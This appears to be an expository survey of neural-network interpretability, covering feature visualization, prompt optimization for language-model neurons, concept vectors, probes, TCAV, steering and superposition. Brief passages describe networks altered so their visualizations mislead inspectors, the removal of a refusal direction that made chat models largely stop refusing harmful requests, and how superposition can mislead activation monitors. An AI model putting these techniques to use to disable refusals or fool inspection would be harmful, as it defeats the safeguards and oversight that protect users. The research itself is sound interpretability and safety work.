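For years, the main evidence for the method was the pictures it produced. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), by Geirhos and colleagues, quotes some of the hopes researchers had for it. These range from Erhan and colleagues' modest wish to understand the functions a network learns to the later statement that feature visualization "helps us answer what the network detects".

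Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one channel, either synthetic ones made with the 2017 method or natural photographs that strongly activate it. They then had to say which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. People who saw synthetic images got 82% right, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images were informative. But people who saw natural photographs, which were meant only as a baseline, got 92% right.

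The new images were photographs too, which may have favoured people who had learned from photographs. The test also did not cover inputs missing from the collection, where a generated picture should be most useful. Still, predicting how a neuron responds to ordinary pictures is a basic use of an explanation, and people did it better after learning from photographs, which are easier to obtain than generated pictures.

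*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) used the same kind of task on nine vision models. Neither larger models nor more training data made neurons easier for people to understand, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic problem. They altered networks so that a neuron's visualization showed any picture they chose, while the networks behaved nearly the same on ordinary photographs. This is possible because generated pictures differ so much from photographs that a small added circuit can detect which kind it is given and process each differently. They also found that unaltered networks process the two kinds of image differently. Someone inspecting a network built by others therefore can't rely on generated pictures alone.

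Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they used it to form hypotheses that they then checked. The picture generated for one neuron showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different pictures, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they guessed that the neuron responded to fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, and one of them showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

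A check of this kind would also expose many misleading pictures, since a false hypothesis should fail on real photographs. Photographs are easier to get than generated pictures and were more helpful in the 2021 test. The best reason to start with a generated picture is that photographs contain things that usually occur together, so they may not show which of those things the neuron responds to. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a neuron whose top photographs show clouds against the sky. Its generated picture suggests that the neuron responds to fluffy things in general, including ropes.

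### Why text resists the method

Gradient ascent needs small steps, which tokens don't allow. As Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) note in *What does BERT dream of?*, a pixel can turn gradually from green to red, but the word "green" can't turn gradually into the word "red". A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. Gradient ascent can change this vector gradually, but the result may not be the embedding of any token.

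Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, generated input vectors to excite neurons and measured how close those vectors were to real words. The average cosine similarity between a generated vector and the nearest real word was only 0.24, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

So they used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which has the program optimize a mixture of words. At each position, the program assigns a weight to every word in the vocabulary, and the weights add up to 1. It adds random noise and gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which increases the differences between the weights. Without the noise, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1 become about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.25. By the end, one word has nearly all the weight.

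Poerner and colleagues tested the method on a small network trained on photograph captions, in which one part predicts the next word and the other predicts what the scene looks like. The generated phrases activated the target neurons significantly more than the best phrases from the captions did, whereas phrases from simpler forms of gradient ascent did not match the captions. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best phrase in the captions was "finish line at a horse". The generated phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", suggested that the neuron also responds to motorbike racing.

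Bäuerle and Wexler tried the same trick on the much larger BERT, and it worked only some of the time. They began with one of the ten sentences from a large corpus that most activated the neuron, so the program only had to improve on it, yet it often ended with a lower activation. They found two likely reasons:

- **The program can discard the best word too early.** In one run "hands" was the most activating word for its position, but it had a low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, only three word fragments remained, and none of them activated the neuron much.
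- **Similar words need not have similar effects.** The word "for" strongly activated one neuron, but the words with the nearest embeddings did not. A gradient is of little use for finding such an isolated peak.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the optimized input be a real word. For each of 924 neurons in BERT, they compared the optimized input with the word that activated the neuron most. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the words. The average similarity between an optimized input and its nearest word was 0.12, about the same as between "sofa" and "unit". Inputs optimized for 250 to 450 neurons at once were close to real words.

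They conclude that single neurons in BERT do not stand for words, and that explaining a neuron by its most activating word misses nearly all of its potential. The second conclusion is doubtful because they used no penalty to constrain the inputs they generated, although they cite the work on penalties in computer vision. An image network also responds most strongly to static when nothing constrains the picture. BERT never receives inputs like the generated ones in normal use, so the high activations may reveal little about what the neurons do there.

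### The path to SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, announced prompt generation as "a new interpretability method for language models". Their method searches for the prompt that makes a model most likely to continue with a chosen word. They modelled it on feature visualization for image classifiers and added a penalty to keep the prompt's embeddings near those of real tokens.

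Rumbelow and Watkins made their best-known finding during a side check. Their method relies on related tokens having nearby embeddings, so they grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". Many of them lay close to the centre of all 50,257 token embeddings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". Given other strings, a GPT-3 model replied that it could not hear them, or insulted them. They tested the whole vocabulary and found 374 tokens that the models could not reliably repeat, and classed about 133 of these as "truly weird".

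Prompt generation targets the model's output rather than a neuron inside it, so it overlaps only partly with the earlier work on text. But the obstacle was the same, and both approaches moved through embedding space while staying near real tokens.

### Prompts that read like text

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, gave up on gradual changes altogether. Their program swaps whole tokens and uses the gradient only to guess which swaps are worth trying. It seeks a prompt t that maximizes

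f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token),

where f(t) is the neuron's activation and the surprise is high when a language model considers a token unlikely after the tokens before it. This second term is the counterpart of the smoothness penalty for pictures. Since the best λ differs from neuron to neuron, the program works on eight prompts at once, each with its own λ. In every round it

1. uses the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacements for each token;
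2. makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token;
3. keeps the best prompt for each of the eight values of λ.

After 300 rounds, the researcher can choose between prompts that read well and prompts that activate the neuron more.

The researchers applied this method to Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron responded to "for example" and "i.e." in ordinary text. Generated prompts showed that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations that hardly anyone writes, such as "ie for example". Among prompts about as fluent as ordinary text, the best generated ones produced higher activations than any that the researchers found in 500 million tokens of real text.

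A single successful prompt would hide the method's weaknesses. Over 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. At activations below about 5, the neuron also responds to many unrelated things, so the worst runs missed its main theme. A second neuron remained unexplained. When Thompson and colleagues used random directions as targets and allowed only fluent prompts, searching 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than their program.

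These attempts on text were less isolated from one another than they might seem:

| Work | Vision work it cites | Earlier attempts on text it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Poerner and colleagues, 2018 | Simonyan and colleagues, DeepDream | None |
| Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020 | DeepDream | Poerner and colleagues |
| Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023 | Feature visualization in general | None where they explain the method |
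| Baeumel and colleagues, 2023 | Erhan and colleagues, *Feature Visualization* and others | Poerner and colleagues, Bäuerle and Wexler |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2024 | DeepDream, *Feature Visualization* and others | Poerner and colleagues, Bäuerle and Wexler |

All five adapted a method from computer vision and acknowledged doing so. Rumbelow and Watkins seem to have arrived at their method without drawing on the earlier attempts on text, and neither of the two later papers cites their work. The 2024 forum post on sparse autoencoders connected the two lines of research. It describes their 2023 method as an early attempt that needed a lot of tuning, and applies Thompson and colleagues' program to the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. One direction had seemed to represent prohibition, but the generated prompts were mostly about meetings, so the researchers dropped that interpretation.

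### Testing the prompts on people

Neither Poerner and colleagues nor Thompson and colleagues tested whether their prompts help people understand a neuron. Poerner and colleagues assumed that a higher activation means a better representation.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) did involve people in *ADAPT*. Their program builds several prompts by adding likely words, then improves them by swapping tokens. It keeps groups of prompts separate so that they don't all end up expressing the same idea. They tested it on 486 directions from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The program reached a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' method on 78.6% of the directions, but the setup put that method at a disadvantage because much of its work goes into making prompts fluent.

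For 60 of the directions, three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the real examples). Prompts from the new method scored significantly higher than those from plain token swapping. Among the plain prompts, scores correlated with activation (0.645), which gives some support to the 2018 assumption. Adding a fluency penalty did not significantly change the scores, even though plain token swapping usually produces gibberish. Naturalness may therefore matter less for prompts than for pictures, at least when the target is a direction chosen to have a single meaning.

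The raters saw an explanation of each direction and its top examples from real text, so their scores measure how well a prompt fits an explanation the reader already has. Borowski and colleagues had asked people to predict a channel's response from the images alone, and compared generated images with natural ones. Cardoso and colleagues used the real examples only as a reference, so their test can't show whether a reader would learn more from a generated prompt than from a few sentences in a corpus.

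## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

With labelling and activation maximization, a researcher picks a neuron or direction and tries to find out what it responds to. A researcher can also start from a concept, such as stripes or honesty, and look for the direction that represents it. To do this, the researcher runs examples with and without the concept through the network and uses the two sets of activations to compute a direction, called a concept vector. This vector can help detect the concept in new inputs, measure how much the output depends on the concept, or change the output.

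### Arithmetic on words and faces

Word vectors popularized the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig showed that many relations between words, such as the one between "king" and "queen", correspond to roughly constant differences between their vectors. Others had already looked for meaning in the geometry of vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the methods to earlier research on word meaning that used simpler word vectors. Barez and colleagues go back to 1991, when Elman looked for the main directions of variation in a small network's activations and tracked how the activations moved along them as the network read a sentence word by word.

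In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi, who later led the study of misleading neuron labels in BERT, worked with colleagues to find a gender direction in word vectors. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the direction that best accounted for all ten differences (their first principal component). Along this direction "nurse" lay towards "she" and "maestro" towards "he". To reduce such stereotypes, they removed the gender component from the vectors of words that should be neutral. If g is the gender direction with length 1 and w is a word's vector, the new vector is w − (w·g)g. Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that stereotyped words still clustered together afterwards, so the single direction had captured only part of the gender information in the vectors.

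Computer-vision researchers tried the same arithmetic on pictures. In 2015 Alec Radford, who later found the sentiment neuron, and two colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face. They averaged the lists behind three pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions and added the average for neutral men. The generator turned the result into pictures of smiling men. They used averages because single pictures gave unstable results. They presented this as a counterpart of the word-vector result, although their directions were in the generator's input, not in its layers' activations.

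### Probes

Training a linear probe is another way to get a direction. If a is the activation vector for an input, the probe computes w·a + b and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. Training adjusts the weights w and the number b to make the predictions as good as possible. The direction is w, which is at right angles to the flat boundary between the activation vectors that give a positive result and those that give a negative one.

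In 2016 Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear probe on each layer of several image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. The same year Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik used simple classifiers to test whether a sentence's vector records who did what to whom. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first probes in NLP interpretability to that year, but Barez and colleagues list two works from 2015 among those that popularized probing. Computer vision and language processing therefore took up the method at nearly the same time, and which field was first depends on what counts as a probe.

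A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also have learned the task by itself, and researchers later added control tasks to check for this. Giulianelli and colleagues addressed the first problem in 2018. They trained probes to tell from an LSTM's activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When a probe gave the wrong answer, they changed the activations slightly to correct the answer, and the network then made fewer mistakes in verb agreement. Language researchers were using probes to change a model's behaviour several years before "steering" became a common word for it.

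### How TCAV works

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "concept activation vector" and TCAV, a test that uses these vectors. Researchers can use TCAV to test, for example, whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. About 30 pictures of a concept were sometimes enough.
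2. Record the activations of both sets in a chosen layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. Its weights, rescaled to length 1, are the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score rises as its activations move along v.
4. Find the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises. This is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the process with other random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

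The quantity in the third step is a directional derivative. If a is the activation vector for photograph x, and g is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score, then

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [g(a + εv) − g(a)] / ε = ∇g(a)·v.

For example, if adding 0.01v raises the zebra score from 4.00 to 4.02, S(x) is about 2. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets the maximum score of 1.

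The repetition is needed because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. "Striped" was the most important of the textures that passed. The test also showed that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognize gender.

To check the scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, where some captions were wrong. They measured how much each network relied on the captions by removing them and testing its accuracy. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

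Kim and colleagues acknowledged that they were adapting earlier research, citing Mikolov's work on words, similar work on image generators, and Alain and Bengio's probes. They added a way to connect the direction to the network's output and a statistical test of the result.

### From measuring to steering

Steering also moves the activations along a concept vector, from a to

a′ = a + αv,

where α sets the strength. For small α, the output changes by about α times the directional derivative: g(a + αv) ≈ g(a) + αS(x). TCAV therefore measures the effect of an extremely small amount of steering. With S(x) = 2, the formula predicts that steering with α = 0.5 raises the zebra score by about 1. At larger strengths the prediction becomes unreliable, because the network's response to the added vector is seldom a straight line.

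Steering methods differ mainly in how they find v. In 2022 Subramani, Suresh and Peters used gradient descent to search for vectors that made GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence almost word for word. They could then turn negative reviews into positive ones by adding and subtracting such vectors. In 2023 Turner and colleagues found a vector without a search. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the result while the model continued another text. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of word-vector analogies in both methods.

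Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced later in 2023, uses many pairs of inputs that differ in a concept such as honesty. One of its main procedures takes the first principal component of the differences between the paired activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had computed the gender direction in nearly the same way seven years earlier, using word vectors instead of a language model's activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat models. They subtracted each activation vector's component along this direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with gender, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

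Some people also moved between the fields. Wattenberg and Viégas, who worked on TCAV, joined Kenneth Li on a 2023 method called inference-time intervention, which steers a language model towards true answers. They tried steering along a probe's weights and along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. The second direction worked better, for a reason brain researchers had explained ten years earlier.

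### Why a classifier's weights point the wrong way

Kim and colleagues describe a concept vector as pointing in the direction of the activations of the concept's examples, and then compute it from a classifier's weights. These two directions can be quite different. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that its activation vector is

c(1, 0) + n(1, 1),

where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not, and n is noise that has nothing to do with the concept. In a network, n could easily be some other feature. With n equal to −1 or 1, there are four possible inputs:

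| Concept c | Noise n | Activations | Reading along (1, −1) | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The best classifier weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the noise and leaves c. But the concept changes only the first neuron. The average activation vector is (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the weights.

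The weights are good for detecting the concept but bad for steering, and the difference of means is the reverse. The difference of means is a poor detector here because the second input has a higher reading than the third, although only the third contains the concept. It is exactly right for steering, since adding (1, 0) to the second input gives (2, 1), the activations of the fourth. Adding the weights instead gives (2, 0), which none of the four inputs produces. Since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), this raises the concept by 2 and also lowers the noise by 1.

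TCAV can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the network's output is the second neuron's activation. The concept does not affect this output, but moving along (1, −1) lowers it for every input, so the TCAV score is 0 and the concept appears to count against the class. Repeating the test with new random pictures won't reveal the mistake if the same noise tilts the weights every time.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a vector proportional to the difference of means. In the table, the two neurons have variances of 1.25 and 1 and a covariance of 1, so the product is (1.25 − 1, 1 − 1) = (0.25, 0), which points along (1, 0).

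### The lesson in neuroimaging, vision and language

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) begins with the same example. One electrode records a brain signal and a heartbeat, a second records only the heartbeat, and the best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1. Someone who reads a large weight as a sign of relevant brain activity would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at the second electrode. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to the channel that contains no information about the class as to the one that does.

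Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract the signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal changes the data a pattern. They give the covariance formula for turning filters into patterns, and credit several earlier works, including a 2005 method by Parra and colleagues that leads to the same answer. The paper appeared in *NeuroImage* in 2014 and won the journal's award for the best paper of the year. The correction has since become routine in that field. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies a "Haufe transformation" from a standard software package.

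Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues brought the lesson to research on image networks in May 2017 with *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They credited Haufe and colleagues and used the numbers above, with a signal along (1, 0), a distractor along (1, 1) and weights of (1, −1). They also tested the idea on VGG16, a large image classifier, and found that directions learned from the data captured more of the information in the neurons' inputs than the neurons' weights did.

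Sven Dähne co-wrote both this paper and the neuroimaging paper. Been Kim, another co-author of this paper, published TCAV six months later. The TCAV paper defines a concept vector by the classifier's weights and cites neither work. Kim clearly knew of the problem, so ignorance of the literature can't explain the missing citations. Perhaps the team did not connect a warning about explaining individual neurons with a method for testing concepts. Many later users of TCAV inherited the problem along with the method.

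In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) cite both Haufe and Kindermans and propose computing concept vectors as patterns. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference of means. To establish the true direction, they made pairs of pictures that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of a skin lesion. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than a classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three of their controlled datasets. As expected, the weights were better at distinguishing pictures with the concept from those without it.

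They then checked whether this affected TCAV scores. They generated cartoon birds whose species could be identified from only one body part, so a network that had learned the task had to use that part. The difference of means gave the strongest possible TCAV result on all three networks. Classifier weights did so on only one, and gave the wrong sign for one species defined by its wings.

Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore misleading marks in the pictures. For VGG16, the share of importance that a saliency method assigned to the added timestamps fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54–60% with classifier weights. For ResNet18, another image classifier, the share hardly changed with either kind of vector. The difference of means also reduced ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%, although it did best on pictures with timestamps.

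The same point came up again in research on language models, with a different explanation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 models. They describe a case where the directions for truth and another feature are not at right angles. A standard linear probe then learns a direction angled away from the other feature, which misses the direction of truth. They propose using the difference of means instead, which they call "mass-mean probing". This method classified statements about as accurately as other probes, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's answers.

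Marks and Tegmark do not mention Haufe or Pahde where they explain the problem. They take the term "interference" from Anthropic's work on superposition and credit the correction for detection to Fisher, who published it in 1936. Fisher's formula gets classifier weights by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two groups, so it is essentially the neuroimaging correction in reverse. Marks and Tegmark also credit Li and colleagues with the first use of mean differences to steer towards truth. They therefore knew and credited the earlier mathematics, but they seem to have arrived independently at the warning about interpreting weights. The current version of Pahde and colleagues' paper cites other work from 2023 but does not mention Marks and Tegmark.

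Marks and Tegmark also address the problem that another feature in a dataset may correlate with truth. In "The city of Paris is in France", the ending is both true and closely associated with Paris, while in "The city of Paris is not in France" the same ending makes the sentence false. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the larger LLaMA-2-70B they shared a direction. A concept vector computed from only one kind of statement might therefore represent something other than truth, whether the researcher uses the difference of means or any other formula. To address this, Marks and Tegmark included datasets with opposite kinds of statement.

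*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) continues the older practice of identifying the "truth direction" with the vector at right angles to a classifier's boundary, even though it also uses Marks and Tegmark's method. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes network dissection, TCAV and probes in the same mathematical terms. For methods that discover concepts automatically, it distinguishes an encoder, which reads concepts from the activations, from a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the concepts. This is close to the difference between filters and patterns. But it describes TCAV using only a classifier that reads the concept, although TCAV also requires information about how the concept changes the activations.

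### Disputes over credit

In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop who wrote a well-known review of probing, welcomed the representation engineering paper as important work but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this work included direct precedents and better baselines.

The complaint is fair about the calculation, since researchers had long computed directions from pairs and used probes to change activations. But the new work extended the method to large chat models and to concepts that matter for safety, such as honesty and the pursuit of power, and it treated monitoring and controlling a concept as parts of one programme. The lack of comparisons is a bigger problem than the lack of credit, because readers can't tell how much the new procedure improves on an ordinary probe.

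An earlier dispute concerned contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted to find out what a model treats as true without telling it which statements are true. The method takes pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". It trains a probe to give each statement a probability, p₁ and p₂, that minimizes

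(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

In 2023, a critic within the AI safety community objected that Burns and colleagues' method was a form of probing under an unfamiliar name. The critic suggested calling it "contrastive probing", pointed to earlier probes that had needed no labels, and complained that the paper did not discuss the probing literature. The critic also considered "self-supervised" more accurate than "unsupervised", because someone has to construct the pairs. The method was on a list of supposed rediscoveries, and a reader replied that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable.

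The case for novelty is stronger here than for representation engineering. Most probes learn from labels, and people can't supply reliable labels for questions that a model answers better than they do. Training on consistency alone was a new solution to that problem, although some earlier probes had also done without labels. The probing literature's warnings about what a successful probe proves would still have been useful. Many features other than truth differ between the two members of a pair, and a probe that finds one of them can satisfy both terms of the formula. Marks and Tegmark report that these probes often fail to generalize, and suggest that the probes may have found features that merely correlate with truth.

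### Persona vectors and monitors

Later work has automated the choice of examples. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a system that needs only the name and a short description of a character trait, such as sycophancy. A language model writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions to ask. The persona vector is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't. This difference of means is the kind of direction that the neuroimaging work recommends for representing an effect.

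Besides steering, the researchers used these vectors to help predict, from the activations just before an answer, whether the answer would show the trait. Changes along the vector during further training tracked changes in the model's character, and the researchers could also use the vector to flag training examples likely to cause them. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training made the model less likely to acquire that trait. The researchers' explanation is that the added vector already supplies the change that the training data would otherwise teach, so the model learns less of it.

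In January 2026 Lu and colleagues applied a similar calculation to a model's character as a whole. Their "assistant axis" is the difference between a model's average activations as its usual helpful self and its average activations when it plays other characters. They found that models could drift away from the assistant end in some long conversations. Instead of adding the same amount of the vector every time, they intervened only when the reading along it fell below a threshold τ:

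a′ = a + max(0, τ − a·v)v,

where v has length 1. If the threshold is 5 and the reading is 3, for instance, this adds 2v, while a reading of 6 stays as it is. An intervention of this kind leaves most ordinary conversations alone, which constant steering does not.

Steering may not be the best way to control a model. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, telling the model what to do worked better than any of the steering methods tested. Probes have a clearer practical advantage as monitors, because they reuse activations the model already computes and so need little extra computation. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that work on probes for detecting misuse had informed the deployment of such probes in Gemini, the company's chatbot. Probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, so the researchers had to design new kinds. Some of the truth probes of 2022 and 2023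 similarly failed on statements containing the word "not".

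## Neurons with several meanings and the names given to them

A concept's direction usually involves many neurons, and a single neuron can contribute to the directions of several unrelated concepts. For example, the image neuron mentioned earlier is active on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues at OpenAI called such neurons polysemantic in *Zoom In* (2020), but others had noticed them earlier. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists sightings in image networks, including one from 2016. It also cites a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

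One possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has to store features A, B and C in a layer with two neurons. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The first neuron then responds to all three features and the second to B and C.

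The next layer detects which features are active by measuring its input along each direction. It then applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged.

| Active features | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

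When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the unwanted readings and the result is exact. When two are active, each weakens the other's reading, an effect researchers call interference. When three are active, they cancel out completely.

How well this arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. If the network instead gives A and B a neuron each and always guesses p for C, its average squared error is p(1 − p). The 120-degree arrangement has an error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5p²(1 + p). This is lower than p(1 − p) when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.017 with shared neurons and 0.09 with separate ones, while at p = 0.5 it is 0.56 with shared neurons and 0.25 with separate ones.

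### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They generated lists of numbers x, in which each number stands for a feature and is 0 most of the time. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction. In the example above, the columns are the three directions and b is 0. Training minimizes the squared differences between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

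With two neurons for five features, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When all the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones as directions at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was 0 in 80% of cases, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula for the error of such a network, in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction:

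Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks when the network represents more features. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, positively or negatively, and this increase always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. A ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless as long as only one feature is active.

When the researchers varied how rare and how important a feature was, the network switched abruptly between not representing it, representing it in dimensions shared with other features, and giving it its own dimension. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results, though the Redwood team found that where these switches occurred depended heavily on the activation function.

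The evidence that large networks do the same is less direct. Elhage and colleagues point out that GoogLeNet has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. This fits their model, since later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things. But researchers already knew about this pattern, so it supports the model less than a successful prediction would have. Elhage and colleagues also doubt that the pentagons and other shapes occur in real networks.

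Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, most of its concept detectors disappeared, although the rotation could not have added any features. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the network had enough neurons for all the features.

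If the hypothesis is right, superposition makes it hard to compile a complete list of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues, and later Cunningham and colleagues, hoped such a list would help rule out deception. Superposition can also mislead a monitor that compares activations with a concept vector, because unrelated features may overlap with that vector. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) still call interference a central issue in moving from explaining a model's answer to one prompt to understanding the whole model.

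### Distributed representations and entanglement

The idea that one unit can serve several concepts is much older than these terms. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues described distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The same year Smolensky argued that one can describe a network either by its units or by such patterns, much as one can describe a point using either of two sets of axes.

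"Distributed" soon had two meanings. Elhage and colleagues explain them with an example from earlier work on the brain, in which 16 items combine four shapes with four colours. A purely local code has one neuron for each item, such as the red triangle. One distributed code uses four neurons for shapes and four for colours, so each neuron still has a single clear meaning. Another numbers the items from 0 to 15 in binary, which takes only four neurons. Because it has fewer neurons than the eight shapes and colours it represents, this code is comparable to superposition. Thorpe had discussed codes of this kind in 1989 under the name "distributed coding".

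In 2012 Bengio and colleagues popularized another pair of terms, "entangled" and "disentangled." They wanted networks to "disentangle the factors of variation" in data, such as the lighting in a picture and the position of an object. In an entangled representation, changing one factor changes many coordinates.

### Word senses as sums of vectors

Language researchers encountered multiple meanings in a more literal form. "Tie" can refer to clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, yet a program gives the word only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses:

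v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(match) + α₃v(fastening).

They wrote that a word's senses lie in "linear superposition", meaning that the word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses. In their theory, each weight is the share of the word's uses with that sense. If "tie" meant clothing in 300 of 400 uses and a drawn match in the other 100, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. (Their first author, Sanjeev Arora, is not the Arora of the 2026 study of neurons.)

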